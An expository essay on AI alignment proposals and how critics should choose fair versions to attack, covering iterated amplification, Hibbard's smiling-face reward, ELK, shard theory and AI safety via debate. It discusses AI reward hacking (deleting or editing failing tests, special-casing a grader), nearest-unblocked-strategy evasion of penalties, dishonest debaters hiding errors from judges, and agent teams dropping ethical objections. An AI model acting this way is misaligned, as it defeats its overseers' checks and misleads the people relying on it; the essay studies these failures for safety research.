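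He relies on two other methods. Informed oversight gives a smarter overseer enough insight into an assistant's thinking to recognise the harmful effects of its actions. The overseer of the Rubik's Cube program, for example, should be able to find out about the phone signals. Worst-case training means searching in advance for situations where the assistant would behave very badly, or for proof that it wouldn't.

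| Yudkowsky's objection | Christiano's answer | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Day-long agents understand too little | Divide the thinking among many of them | People can divide hard problems safely |
| Long runs yield too few examples | Keep the runs short | The same |
| Exact imitation costs too much | Accept inexact imitation | Something else keeps the assistant safe |
| Inexact imitation gives no guarantee | Use informed oversight and worst-case training | Both methods work |

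These answers reopen two of the eight rows, the ones that combine day-long runs with inexact imitation. Christiano can start with either a capable or a weak agent, because he aims for a design in which being "a lot dumber" makes the assistant less useful but not less safe.

The reopened rows depend heavily on the claim that people can divide hard thinking. In Zhu's description of the training, the amplified group is much stronger than the old assistant and the new assistant ends up in between, so the group can check it. Thorough checks take a lot of work, so the group makes them at random and severely penalises any sign of subversion. But the group consists of short-lived agents, who can understand what the new assistant is doing only if they can divide that work too. If they can't, Christiano loses both the extra ability and the oversight.

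Zhu's own answers show why it helps to consider the parts together. To argue that modest thinkers can get far, he supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, starting from arithmetic, and that each 20-point drop makes progress 100 times slower. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or 2 billion. But this calculation is for one person who remembers everything, which is the long-run setting, so it doesn't show that day-long agents could do the same.

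Zhu gives the agents a shared memory so that knowledge can build up, and compares them to ants in a colony. This makes the group more capable, but as in the Chinese room thought experiment, the group could do things that none of its members understands. Zhu says he is still confused about the details. One open problem he lists is whether people can divide every important task without becoming "human transistors" in a machine that none of them understands.

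### Asking for one joint setting

Each objection to a scheme may fail against some version of it even though no single version escapes them all, as in the table of eight combinations. To claim that one version escapes every objection, a proposer should give every free variable a value and keep those values while answering each objection. If an answer changes a value, the proposer should recheck the earlier objections.

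Yudkowsky stated the demand constructively as a list of things that would make him interested in the scheme. He used D for the degree of imperfection in the imitation and required all of these to hold for the same D:

- AIs that can imitate people this well arrive before other AIs end the world.
- The imitations stay as good as the people they copy, even after repeated rounds.
- Groups of imitations are capable enough to make a decisive difference, and the goodness of the members carries over to the group.
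- Developers can trust the AIs that do the imitating, or can combine untrusted ones safely, with a slowdown closer to twentyfold than a millionfold.

Using the same D throughout stops the proposer from assuming a near-perfect copy when assessing safety and then a rough one when assessing cost.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes one form of amplification as a complete scheme. A model learns to imitate a person who has access to the model, and whenever the target of imitation changes, the person and the model together inspect the model being trained. Many details are still open, but a critic can at least ask whether the imitation and the inspection work together.

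The test also applies to critics, because an objection to short runs and an objection to long runs break different versions of the scheme. If the proposer won't choose a version, the critic has to address each one. Yudkowsky did this, and Christiano thanked him for it. But Yudkowsky hadn't said precisely which tasks he expected people to be unable to divide. Christiano wanted to settle the disagreement with experiments, but he couldn't design one until he knew what Yudkowsky would count as hard.

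### Open problems and contradictions

Christiano could describe a consistent setting, but he couldn't build it. He treated the difficulties Yudkowsky raised as open problems, which a research programme can be expected to have.

A contradiction is a pair of requirements that no version of the scheme can satisfy together. For example, if only a superintelligence can imitate people exactly, a scheme can't depend on exact imitation and also avoid using a superintelligence. More research won't help unless the proposer gives up one of the two requirements. An open problem is a part that nobody knows how to build yet, but that the rest of the scheme allows. On a list of the scheme's settings, a contradiction is two conflicting entries and an open problem is a blank entry.

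Christiano treated informed oversight and worst-case training as parts of the scheme to be filled in later. He thought both were hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic, and he felt he was making steady progress. He also thought the work would be useful even if the scheme failed. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports his view that amplification probably shares subproblems with other problems that will matter later.

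*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) describes a small-scale attempt at worst-case training. Researchers trained a classifier to filter out text completions that broke an "avoid injuries" rule, built a tool to help people find cases the classifier missed, and used those cases to improve it. This begins to show how worst-case training could be done, but people could judge these texts for themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether a group can oversee an assistant more capable than any of its members.

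A part left blank can hide the hard part of a scheme, as an undefined term can in a formula. The blank is useful only if it comes with a description of what the missing part must do, and ideally of what would show that it can't exist. Christiano gave both. He said that if Yudkowsky convinced him that either informed oversight or reliability was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. Zhu writes that the agenda is "not very close" to completion and that people often mistake Christiano's optimism for a claim to have solved alignment.

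Yudkowsky accepted much of this. He couldn't name a paper from his own institute that would align a general AI either, and he thought a sane researcher would have a map with the big unsolved areas marked. He recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano could use. But he didn't think a few more insights would make amplification work. He thought it could produce an aligned, powerful AI only for people who already had an aligned superintelligence.

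Yudkowsky is alleging a contradiction. His objection is strong against exact imitation but weaker against the version Christiano defends, which can start from a limited assistant that has no chance of fooling its overseer. The objection works against that version only if small pieces of thinking don't safely add up to a powerful mind, and neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano could settle that by argument.

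### Experiments on dividing up hard thinking

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy tasks. In one, a rule rearranges 64 items, and the AI has to work out where an item ends up after many rearrangements. The question of where an item is after 32 rearrangements can be divided into two, where it is after 16 and where it goes from there after 16 more. The AI learned all five tasks almost as fast as an AI trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

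These results show that the training loop can work without an outside score. But a hand-written program replaced the person, and the researchers say the experiments do not show whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks.

In 2018 Zhu expected evidence on that question from Ought, which was studying how people break tasks down. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post also predicted good demonstrations within one or two years, in which people would divide up a task like inventing Hessian-free optimization without acting as transistors. When a reader asked two years later whether these had appeared, the commenter said they had not, and that progress on easier questions was reasonable but "much slower than I had hoped".

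By 2026 developers were increasingly using teams of AI agents for research, programming and customer service. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents built on the same model. Ten of the twelve tasks asked for business advice, such as how to raise a regional bank's profits, in situations based on US enforcement cases. The other two asked for software, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which patients to treat for sepsis.

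With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the consulting teams scored 0.55 higher on business and 0.48 lower on ethics. Single agents refused more often, which raised their ethics scores, but about 78% of the ethics gap remained after the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also found a gap.

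Transcripts suggest that the division of work was partly to blame. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while those with a narrow job, such as financial projections, did it without considering the ethics. Colleagues ignored the agents who objected and then stopped emailing them. This resembles Yudkowsky's picture of a bureaucracy in which nobody is responsible for the whole, although he and Christiano had already agreed that a system made of good parts isn't necessarily good.

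The gap varies by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly vanished in the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed the same size in the news task. Shen and colleagues found little or no gap with two GPT models.

The teams' higher business scores are only weak evidence for Christiano's claim that groups can outthink their members. The teams gained some of their advantage by doing things that a single agent refused to do, and each member was a full model that could have attempted the whole task alone. The researchers also didn't train a new model on the teams' output, so the experiment doesn't show whether repeated rounds of amplification would widen or close the ethics gap.

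## When is the version under attack a straw man?

In his 2018 critique of iterated amplification, Yudkowsky warned that he might be attacking a version he had made up. Critics rarely give this warning, so the proposer is usually the one who complains of a straw man. The complaint is easy to make when the scheme is only a sketch, because any critic who fills it in will add details the proposer never wrote.

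### Straw men, weak men and hollow men

A critic commits the straw man fallacy by misstating an opponent's position and then refuting the misstatement. Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, argue that a critic can also mislead without misstating anything, by choosing a weak opponent and treating the victory as settling the debate. Philosophers call this the weak man. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, add the hollow man, an attack on a position that nobody holds.

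A critic of "train the AI on human approval", the scheme with twelve versions, can attack a straw man, a weak man or a hollow man. Suppose the proposer wrote that raters would see criticism from a second AI. A critic who attacks the proposal as if raters saw only the AI's own report is attacking a straw man. If another researcher did propose showing raters only that report, a critic who breaks that version and concludes that approval training in general fails is attacking a weak man. If nobody ever proposed that version, the critic is attacking a hollow man.

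In *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), Aikin and Casey argue that a straw man is wrong partly because the critic uses it to try to close the argument. By that standard, a critic who breaks the bare report and concludes only that it fails has not treated anyone unfairly.

Aikin and Casey also point out that the only way to detect a misrepresentation is to know the correct representation. A sketch of a scheme may not have a correct representation, because the proposer may not have decided what the raters will see.

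A critic can err in the proposer's favour too. Aikin and Casey (2016), in *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, use the term "iron man" for inappropriately strengthening someone's argument. Christiano and colleagues assumed honest assistants for the sake of argument, which strengthened their objection to a whole family of schemes. Someone deciding whether to build a scheme shouldn't grant such an assumption, because that would credit the proposer with research nobody has done.

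### Tiny smiling faces

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published a short proposal for making superintelligent machines love people. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more capable machines, so that the reward is positive when people are happy and negative when people are unhappy.

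Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list in 2003 that a machine could earn this reward with a euphoric drug or vast numbers of tiny mannequins. Hibbard (2003) answered that any truly intelligent machine would learn a rich model of human happiness, including family, freedom and meaningful work. He compared such a machine to a baby, whose simple liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother.

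By 2006 the example had changed from mannequins to smiley faces. In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky quoted the 2001 proposal and asked whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Alongside this he told a story about a neural network that the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. As he tells it in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, researchers trained the network on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of empty forest, and it sorted another 100 photographs perfectly. In the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky says he never found an original source for the story.

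Hibbard (2006) replied to the draft by email with three complaints:

- He had never proposed using networks like the Army's.
- Yudkowsky shouldn't assume a recogniser that fails at distinctions any person finds trivial.
- He had replaced the idea in 2004 with a machine that keeps learning what happiness is, guided by people's agreement.

The complaints about the Army's network and the poor recogniser are about a straw man. The complaint about the date is closer to one about a weak man, because Hibbard did publish the 2001 version.

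Yudkowsky said his editors wanted him to quote specific people, and he had looked for a journal article because he didn't think it fair to hold people to emails they had written in half an hour. He said the tank problem affects all supervised learning (training on examples that people have labelled), and that Hibbard hadn't shown an algorithm that avoids it. He added that if a proposer can always blame a poor implementation, the proposer could claim that all anyone needs for a friendly AI is "a computer program", and call the choice of program an implementation issue.

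In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard argued that the scenario contradicts itself because it requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky answered that telling two pictures apart is different from deciding which of them counts as a "smile". The first is easy because the pixels differ, but the second can't be settled from the pictures alone. Suppose the training examples are three human smiles, labelled positive, and some frowns, cats and boats, labelled negative. One rule that fits them accepts only human smiles, and another also accepts molecular smiley faces. The examples don't favour either rule, because none of them is a molecular smiley face.

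*Magical Categories* illustrates how many rules an AI could learn. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Many of these rules fit the same training data, and which one an AI learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others. However large the network, it could still have learned to recognise the weather instead of the intended category.

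This answers the charge of contradiction, since an AI could see the difference and still count both as smiles, but it doesn't show that a real recogniser would do so. Hibbard replied that people broadly agree on what a human is, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the same categories. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the difficulty, because the AI would also have to recognise agreement, and it might count tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement.

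Hibbard also argued that reinforcement learning is a general framework, so his proposal couldn't be faulted for the flaws of a particular algorithm. That is a fair reply to the example of the Army's network. But if any algorithm, known or unknown, may be used, Hibbard is claiming only that some version of the proposal works, and he can't also claim that the proposal includes a good recogniser.

In the best argument in *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky grants Hibbard an AI that identifies smiles exactly as Hibbard would. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful, it can wire a person's face into a permanent smile and make copies. Hibbard therefore can't call this a straw man for assuming a poor recogniser.

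In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded a closely related point, that the AI would maximise its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He credited other researchers with describing the general problem. He still thought the smiley-face claim was wrong, but called it moot.

Hibbard therefore had some reason to complain about the smiley-face example, but his scheme failed anyway. The failure he accepted looks much more like the drug Yudkowsky had mentioned nine years earlier. A drug works on real people, so it doesn't matter how well the AI recognises them. Because Yudkowsky led with the more vivid smiley faces, Hibbard could dispute a detail that the objection didn't need.

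### Loosemore's counter-charge

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, took Hibbard's side. He argued that the smiley-face story and others like it assume one kind of design, which he called Canonical Logical AI. Such an AI stores its goals as explicit statements and calculates how well each possible state of the world satisfies them. It also never doubts its conclusions, a feature he named the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.

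Loosemore's alternative was "swarm relaxation", in which many simple parts adjust to one another until they roughly satisfy a large number of weak constraints. Because no single goal statement controls the system, one mistake should not ruin it. Loosemore counted about seven billion working general intelligences of the swarm kind, meaning people, and none of the logical kind. This is some evidence that such minds are possible, but weak evidence that an artificial one would be kind, since people vary greatly in kindness and nobody had built an artificial one.

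Loosemore also discussed adding code that checks the AI's plans against what the programmers say they want. Yudkowsky had considered one form of this, a rule to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with the code, and warned that the AI might follow the rule by rewiring their brains. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore accused him of having "designed this hypothetical machine to fail". He said that Yudkowsky had slipped in a directive putting efficiency above everything else, and that reordering the directives would fix the problem.

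The passage Loosemore quotes contains no such directive. In it, the AI chooses rewiring because that would satisfy the programmers more completely than any change to the code could, so ranking efficiency lower wouldn't help. But Loosemore also had in mind a rule that the AI must ask before it acts. That rule limits the AI's actions rather than giving it a quantity to maximise, so a warning about maximising satisfaction doesn't refute it.

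Loosemore then faced the same charge. In the discussion of *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a part of his essay, a reader objected that Yudkowsky and his colleague Luke Muehlhauser did not believe the doctrine. Loosemore replied that he had asked Steve Omohundro, another researcher he criticised, who readily accepted that the doctrine was implicit in the kinds of AI they were all discussing. Loosemore was right to ask, but Omohundro's answer did not establish what Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser believed.

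### Plans in someone else's words

In July 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. For Soares, the hard bit was the "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its alignment does not. He discussed more than a dozen plans, most of them through dialogues between himself and an "imaginary" version of the researcher, and concluded that very few people were working on this problem.

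Soares wrote that he was probably misunderstanding the proposals in important ways. In the heading of one dialogue, he described it as "a fairly straw version" of the views of people like Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. He showed a few dialogues to the people concerned, but stopped because this was delaying publication.

One of the proposals Soares criticized was to train AIs to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. He objected that nobody knows how to keep a powerful AI pointed at any goal, let alone one as hard to define as truth. Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the proposers, answered that the work had never been meant to solve the hard part, and called using truthful AI for alignment "more a hypothetical sideshow than a real plan". He hoped the work would help society deal with such problems and draw talented people towards them.

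Soares attributed to Cotton-Barratt a claim he didn't make. This was unfair to Cotton-Barratt, but it didn't undermine the survey's conclusion, because Soares was counting how many people work on the hard part, and Cotton-Barratt agreed that he wasn't one of them.

A survey like this can also create a weak man by leaving out strong proposals. One commenter complained that Soares had ignored an agent with a proof that it wouldn't try to kill everyone if one parameter were set high enough. If the survey missed strong proposals, its conclusion about the field would be unfair, however accurately it summarized the others.

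### Christiano's reply on ELK

Soares presented the case for eliciting latent knowledge through an imaginary Ryan Greenblatt, because Christiano had been on vacation when Soares last tried to understand it. In this version, the reporter reveals any thoughts of deception while the AI is still in training, and another system uses the reporter's answers to bring out the bad behaviour so that training can remove it.

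Soares objected that the AI might gain its most dangerous abilities outside training, much as people gained theirs through culture rather than genes. He also objected that the AI's concepts might quickly become too strange for the reporter to interpret, unless the reporter became so capable that it needed aligning too.

Christiano answered at length in the comments, and spent little of his reply on whether Soares had described the scheme correctly. His main complaint was that the objections were too vague. He listed four ways an AI might gain abilities that could upset his plans:

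- It might search internally for policies that work.
- Patterns of thought inside it might compete, with the most powerful taking over.
- It might work out how to think better.
- It might build new algorithms with dangers of their own.

He thought some of these were real problems but saw no reason to think any were fatal. For example, if an AI is already aligned when it starts improving its own thinking, it will want the improved version to be aligned too, and will treat the danger as a problem to solve. He asked Soares for a specific way an AI might think that would defeat the reporter.

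Christiano corrected Soares on one point. Soares had imagined the reporter "decoding" an alien mind from outside, which would take a great deal of ability. The center's researchers usually consider one small step of training at a time, and ask how to find a good reporter after the step given a good one before it. The objection that a decoder would have to be dangerously capable is much weaker against that version. The objection about abilities gained outside training still stands, because it doesn't depend on the decoder.

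Another researcher defended Soares's approach, saying that finding a faithful, concrete statement of the problem might itself be the hard part, in which case Christiano's method would automatically fail. He called his own summary of Christiano's view uncharitable, and Christiano agreed that it wasn't great. Christiano had used "concrete" to mean only that a critic should be able to give examples of the difficulty and show how it defeats particular approaches, not that the problem had to be formalised.

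Christiano's demand seems reasonable for an objection that is meant to rule out a scheme. An objection can be fair to its target and still be too vague to show which versions of a scheme it breaks. Soares may still have found a real danger, and the vagueness of his objection is not evidence that ELK would survive it.

### What quoting changes

Soares made one exception to his method. He couldn't understand Stuart Armstrong's plan from its published descriptions, so he showed a draft to Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman, who asked him to use their actual words.

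Their approach deals with a problem like the one in the tank story. They had published a set of labelled pictures in which a person's expression always matches an emotion word written on the picture. An AI could learn to predict the labels from either the expression or the word. It then sees unlabelled pictures where the two conflict, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. The AI should notice that both rules fit the labelled pictures and ask a person which one they meant.

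Once he had the quotations, Soares could say exactly what he doubted. He called asking about ambiguous cases a fine, simple tool, but didn't see how it would help anyone give a very capable AI a goal in the first place. He still didn't understand the wider plan. He also thought the delay from this one exchange showed that doing the same for every plan wouldn't have been worth the time.

Readers later disagreed about that trade-off. One wrote that they would be embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases. A critic who quotes the text can at least reason carefully about it, even if they misunderstand its author. Another reader thought a broad survey would be too much work if every summary had to be checked, and asked whether Soares had misrepresented anyone. This reader had skimmed the comments and found no clear case, though Cotton-Barratt had described one under a copy of the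 post on another forum.

### A story written for critics

Later in 2022, Alex Turner gave critics a version to attack. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, he described step by step how fairly simple training might produce an AI that makes lots of diamonds. The AI would count as a success even if it killed everyone, as long as it kept making diamonds. Diamonds are much easier to define than human values, so the exercise tests whether anyone can give an AI a chosen goal at all.

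Turner wasn't confident that events would go as he described, but he expected the general template to work for some sensible set of design choices and said he would be surprised to learn that it was unworkable. He was not trying to build a diamond *maximiser*, which he thought would be extremely hard.

Soares called the proposal admirably concrete and answered it in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. (Shard theory is Turner's view that training gives an AI many separate drives, or "shards", rather than one overall goal.) Soares argued that an AI trained only on diamonds would never learn to think, and that it would pick up the wrong goals, such as wanting glittering things or wanting to be near diamonds, rather than wanting diamonds to exist.

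Turner asked why it should be "rather than" and not "in addition to". The difference matters under his definition of success, because an AI that likes both diamonds and glitter might still make plenty of diamonds, even though it fails as a diamond maximiser. Soares set a stricter standard than Turner had by putting "maximizer" in his title.

Turner agreed that badly formed diamond values were a primary way his story might fail, but he expected simple measures to fix this and considered it "more of a research question than a fatal flaw". When the discussion turned to how much training the story would need, he said he had only been trying to tell any story with the right outcome.

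Another commenter objected to a detail that is harder to avoid. If people label the diamonds during training, their mistakes will usually follow a simple pattern, which the AI can learn too. It might then pursue whatever people would label a diamond. The center's baseline scheme for the SmartVault had the same weakness. To answer this objection, Turner would have to argue that the AI learns about diamonds before it learns about the labels, or change where the labels come from.

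### Four questions about a target

These disputes suggest four questions for anyone who wants to know whether a critic has chosen a fair target.

| Question | Yudkowsky on smiling faces | Soares on ELK | Soares on diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the proposer state or accept this version? | Hibbard published the hard-wired recogniser, but never accepted a poor one | In outline, though not the outside decoder | Yes, except for the maximising |
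| Is it what a competent team would build first? | Probably, since the text describes training on examples | Close to it, since the center's own baseline trains a reporter | Unclear, since Turner offered a template |
| Does the objection use a detail the scheme needs? | The poor recogniser, no; reward for signs of happiness, yes | The decoder, no; reliance on training, perhaps | Training that centres on diamonds, yes; maximising, no |
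| Was the proposer asked? | Yes, before publication | Christiano was away | Turner replied afterwards |

The question about details the scheme needs should carry the most weight, because only that question concerns whether the scheme works. A critic can misquote a proposer, consult nobody, and still find a fault that every version shares. The critic can test for this by removing the disputed detail and checking whether the failure remains. For example, a perfect recogniser would stop Hibbard's scheme from producing smiley faces, but the scheme would still produce permanently smiling people.

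Whether the proposer stated the version, and whether the critic asked, matter more for claims about the proposer than for claims about the scheme. A critic needs less evidence about Hibbard to say "Hibbard's scheme fails" than to say "Hibbard believes that any recogniser would do". Asking is easy when there is one proposer and hard when there are a dozen. A critic who can't ask can mark the version as a guess, as Byrnes did with Silver and Sutton's two-level system, and look for an objection that would hold even if the guess were wrong.

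It is harder to say what a competent team would build first, because people with different experience fill the same gap differently. One check is to give the sketch to engineers who haven't heard the objection and see what they build. If most of them leave out the proposer's preferred safeguard, the proposer can't fairly call it obvious.

### Why break a version its author has abandoned

Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to criticise his 2004 paper instead of the 2001 one. Yudkowsky declined, partly because he saw the same flaw in both and found the older text easier to follow. He also argued that a published mistake can serve as a warning to others. He accepted the same treatment of his own early work, *Creating Friendly AI*, as long as critics made clear that he had moved on.

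The warning is useful because readers can build from a published sketch without knowing what its author later decided. Hibbard wrote in 2006 that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper, though he saw no chance of that happening. The danger is greater for a scheme that is cheap to build. A company in a hurry might well train an AI on quick ratings of the AI's finished reports, even if the inventor of approval training intended something else. The company would learn from the case of the deleted test what it had left out.

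A critic who attacks one version of a proposal should state clearly which version failed, when the proposer published it, and whether a newer one exists. Yudkowsky offered to do roughly this for Hibbard in a footnote mentioning the 2004 paper and linking to Hibbard's rebuttal.

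## When does a better version rescue a scheme?

When the proposer of a broken scheme publishes a newer version, someone has to decide whether to evaluate it afresh. Debate is a good case to study because researchers have documented its repairs since 2018, along with what each one assumes.

### The 2018 protocol

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a game for two AI agents and a human judge:

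1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most useful true information.
5. Training rewards the winner, and one agent's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, debate before a judge where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument, and nothing about other considerations such as the beaches. But if both agents always make the strongest reply available, it is also evidence about all the arguments they didn't make. Similarly, a novice can get a fair idea of which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play a single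 game.

Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting. They also prove that debate with optimal play can solve any problem in PSPACE with a judge who does only a little work. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

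For example, Alice might claim to know how many prime numbers there are below 2^100. Checking the numbers one at a time would take more than 10^30 steps, so Alice also states how many primes are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong, and Bob says which one. Alice then splits that half in two, and after about 100 rounds they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can test. But "optimal play" here means Bob always knows which half contains the error.

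In the 2018 experiment, the agents revealed a few pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier, which acted as the judge. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This was an easy case because pixels are never ambiguous or misleadingly worded.

### Tricks and patches

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials of the game with people as debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters found ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them.

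| What the dishonest debater did | New rule |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Each round ends by selecting one disputed claim for the next round |
| Made true statements that added up to a false impression | The debaters can also argue over which answer the statements support |
| Said something ambiguous and chose its meaning later | Cross-examination: the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater, which doesn't know how the debate continued |
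| Kept returning to the same question | Choosing what to discuss next costs points |
| Claimed to be 99.99% sure when 98% was right | Scores depend on the accuracy of the stated probabilities, not on the number of wins |

A long list of fixes can be a bad sign. It may point to a problem Yudkowsky calls "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI that ranks some plan X as best. Its designers add a penalty that they think covers everything like X. The AI may then choose the plan most similar to X that escapes the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* warns that this plan may be just as dangerous.

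Suppose the developers of the AI that deleted a failing test penalise deleting tests. The AI could then edit the test so that it always passes. If they penalise editing tests too, the AI could write a billing program that recognises the test and returns the expected number. Each ban stops the behaviour it targets, but the AI cheats in another way because none of the bans changes what it gains by cheating.

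Cross-examination began as an answer to ambiguous wording, but it works against any strategy of deciding later what an earlier statement meant. It also makes debate more powerful in theory, extending the 2018 result from PSPACE to NEXP when the debaters are all-powerful. NEXP contains PSPACE and is probably much larger.

### The error that nobody can find

None of the new rules stops a dishonest debater from giving a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

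Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number of more than 600 digits whose prime factors nobody has published. An honest debater can run a test showing that the number has smaller factors. The dishonest debater says it has none and argues in two steps that there are no prime factors below some number X and none above it. Both debaters know that a step is false. But neither can find the factors, so the honest debater can't say which step it is, even if the ranges are split again.

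Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because the two sides' arguments look so different. The physics questions in their experiments worried them more. A dishonest debater could choose a subclaim that was probably true if their answer was right and about 50% likely if it was wrong, argue that it supported the answer, and repeat. After enough repetitions, the debater would either be defending something true or have collected false claims to argue from.

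The honest debater can only reply that there must be an error somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument. If an argument has 100 steps and one error, a judge who checks a random step finds nothing wrong 99 times out of 100.

The 2018 theorem still holds, because it assumes debaters who can always find the error. Barnes and Christiano gave up the hope that real debaters would come close enough to that ability. They concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was small enough for them to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it had many flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument. They had no fix, and they thought iterated amplification might have the same limitation.

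### Excluding a counterexample or explaining it

A proposer could reply that "debate" means debate between agents who can find any error. The philosopher Imre Lakatos called this kind of move "monster-barring" in *Proofs and Refutations*, a book about how mathematicians respond to counterexamples. His main example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces:

corners − edges + faces = 2

By Euler's formula, the number of a solid's vertices minus its edges plus its faces should equal 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A monster-barrer, in Lakatos's term, saves the formula by saying that a hollow cube isn't a proper solid, but the next odd shape will need another exclusion.

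Lakatos preferred to ask which step of the proof the counterexample breaks. One proof removes a face from the solid and stretches the rest out flat. This is impossible with the hollow cube, so the mathematician restricts the formula to solids that can be flattened this way. The restriction explains why the formula fails for the hollow cube. It also indicates that the formula may fail for other shapes, such as a square picture frame, which can't be flattened either and gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

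In his later work on science, Lakatos called a series of theories progressive if new versions predict new facts and some of the predictions come true. He called the series degenerating if new versions only accommodate the latest unfavorable evidence after it appears.

The ban on deleting tests shows why this distinction is useful. The developers wrote the ban down, it stops the original failure, it takes almost no effort, and a critic could break it. Those are all good features in a repair, but the ban doesn't cover an AI that edits tests. Suppose the developers instead show raters a full record of the AI's work, on the theory that the AI cheated because raters couldn't see what it did. Then any trick that leaves a trace in the record should fail, including tricks nobody has thought of yet. If raters keep missing tricks that are plainly visible in the record, the theory is wrong.

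A repair also has to keep what made the scheme attractive. Human approval would be much safer if the AI did only work that raters could easily redo themselves, but then nobody would need the AI.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) prevents Alice from hiding a false step in her argument. In the main protocol, she writes out the entire argument, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and a person judges only that step. Bob can check every step himself because there are no more than Alice had time to write.

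"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that the honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation (one that grows polynomially with the size of the problem), even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. Under the right conditions, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

One of their examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study because, she says, there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. Bob disputes this step, so the question goes to human raters. Alice wins the debate if close to 75% of them see the flaw, and otherwise Bob wins.

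Uncertain judgements like this one make the theorem harder to prove, because small errors in many steps could add up to a wrong conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that if the probabilities of the human answers shift by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements needed grows with K². With the protocol's constants, settling one disputed step takes millions of judgements even when K = 1. Constants in proofs are often larger than necessary, so a practical version might need far fewer.

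A later result suggests that a judge may have to read very little when human uncertainty isn't an issue. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a computation of about a million simple logical steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names a faulty one. The judge can settle the debate by reading 23 bits, 20 to learn which step Bob means and three to check it.

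The 2023 repair answers the obfuscated argument, but its inventors state clearly that it requires Alice to be able to produce an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. Much of the appeal of debate in 2018 was that a short exchange could replace an argument far too big to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI's own reasoning may be short while the version a person could judge is too long for the AI to produce. The repair gives no guarantee in those cases, which may include much of what people want from a superhuman AI.

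The researchers also leave open whether debate could still work if human judges consistently gave wrong answers to some questions, though their model does allow for random disagreement.

### Asking for probabilities

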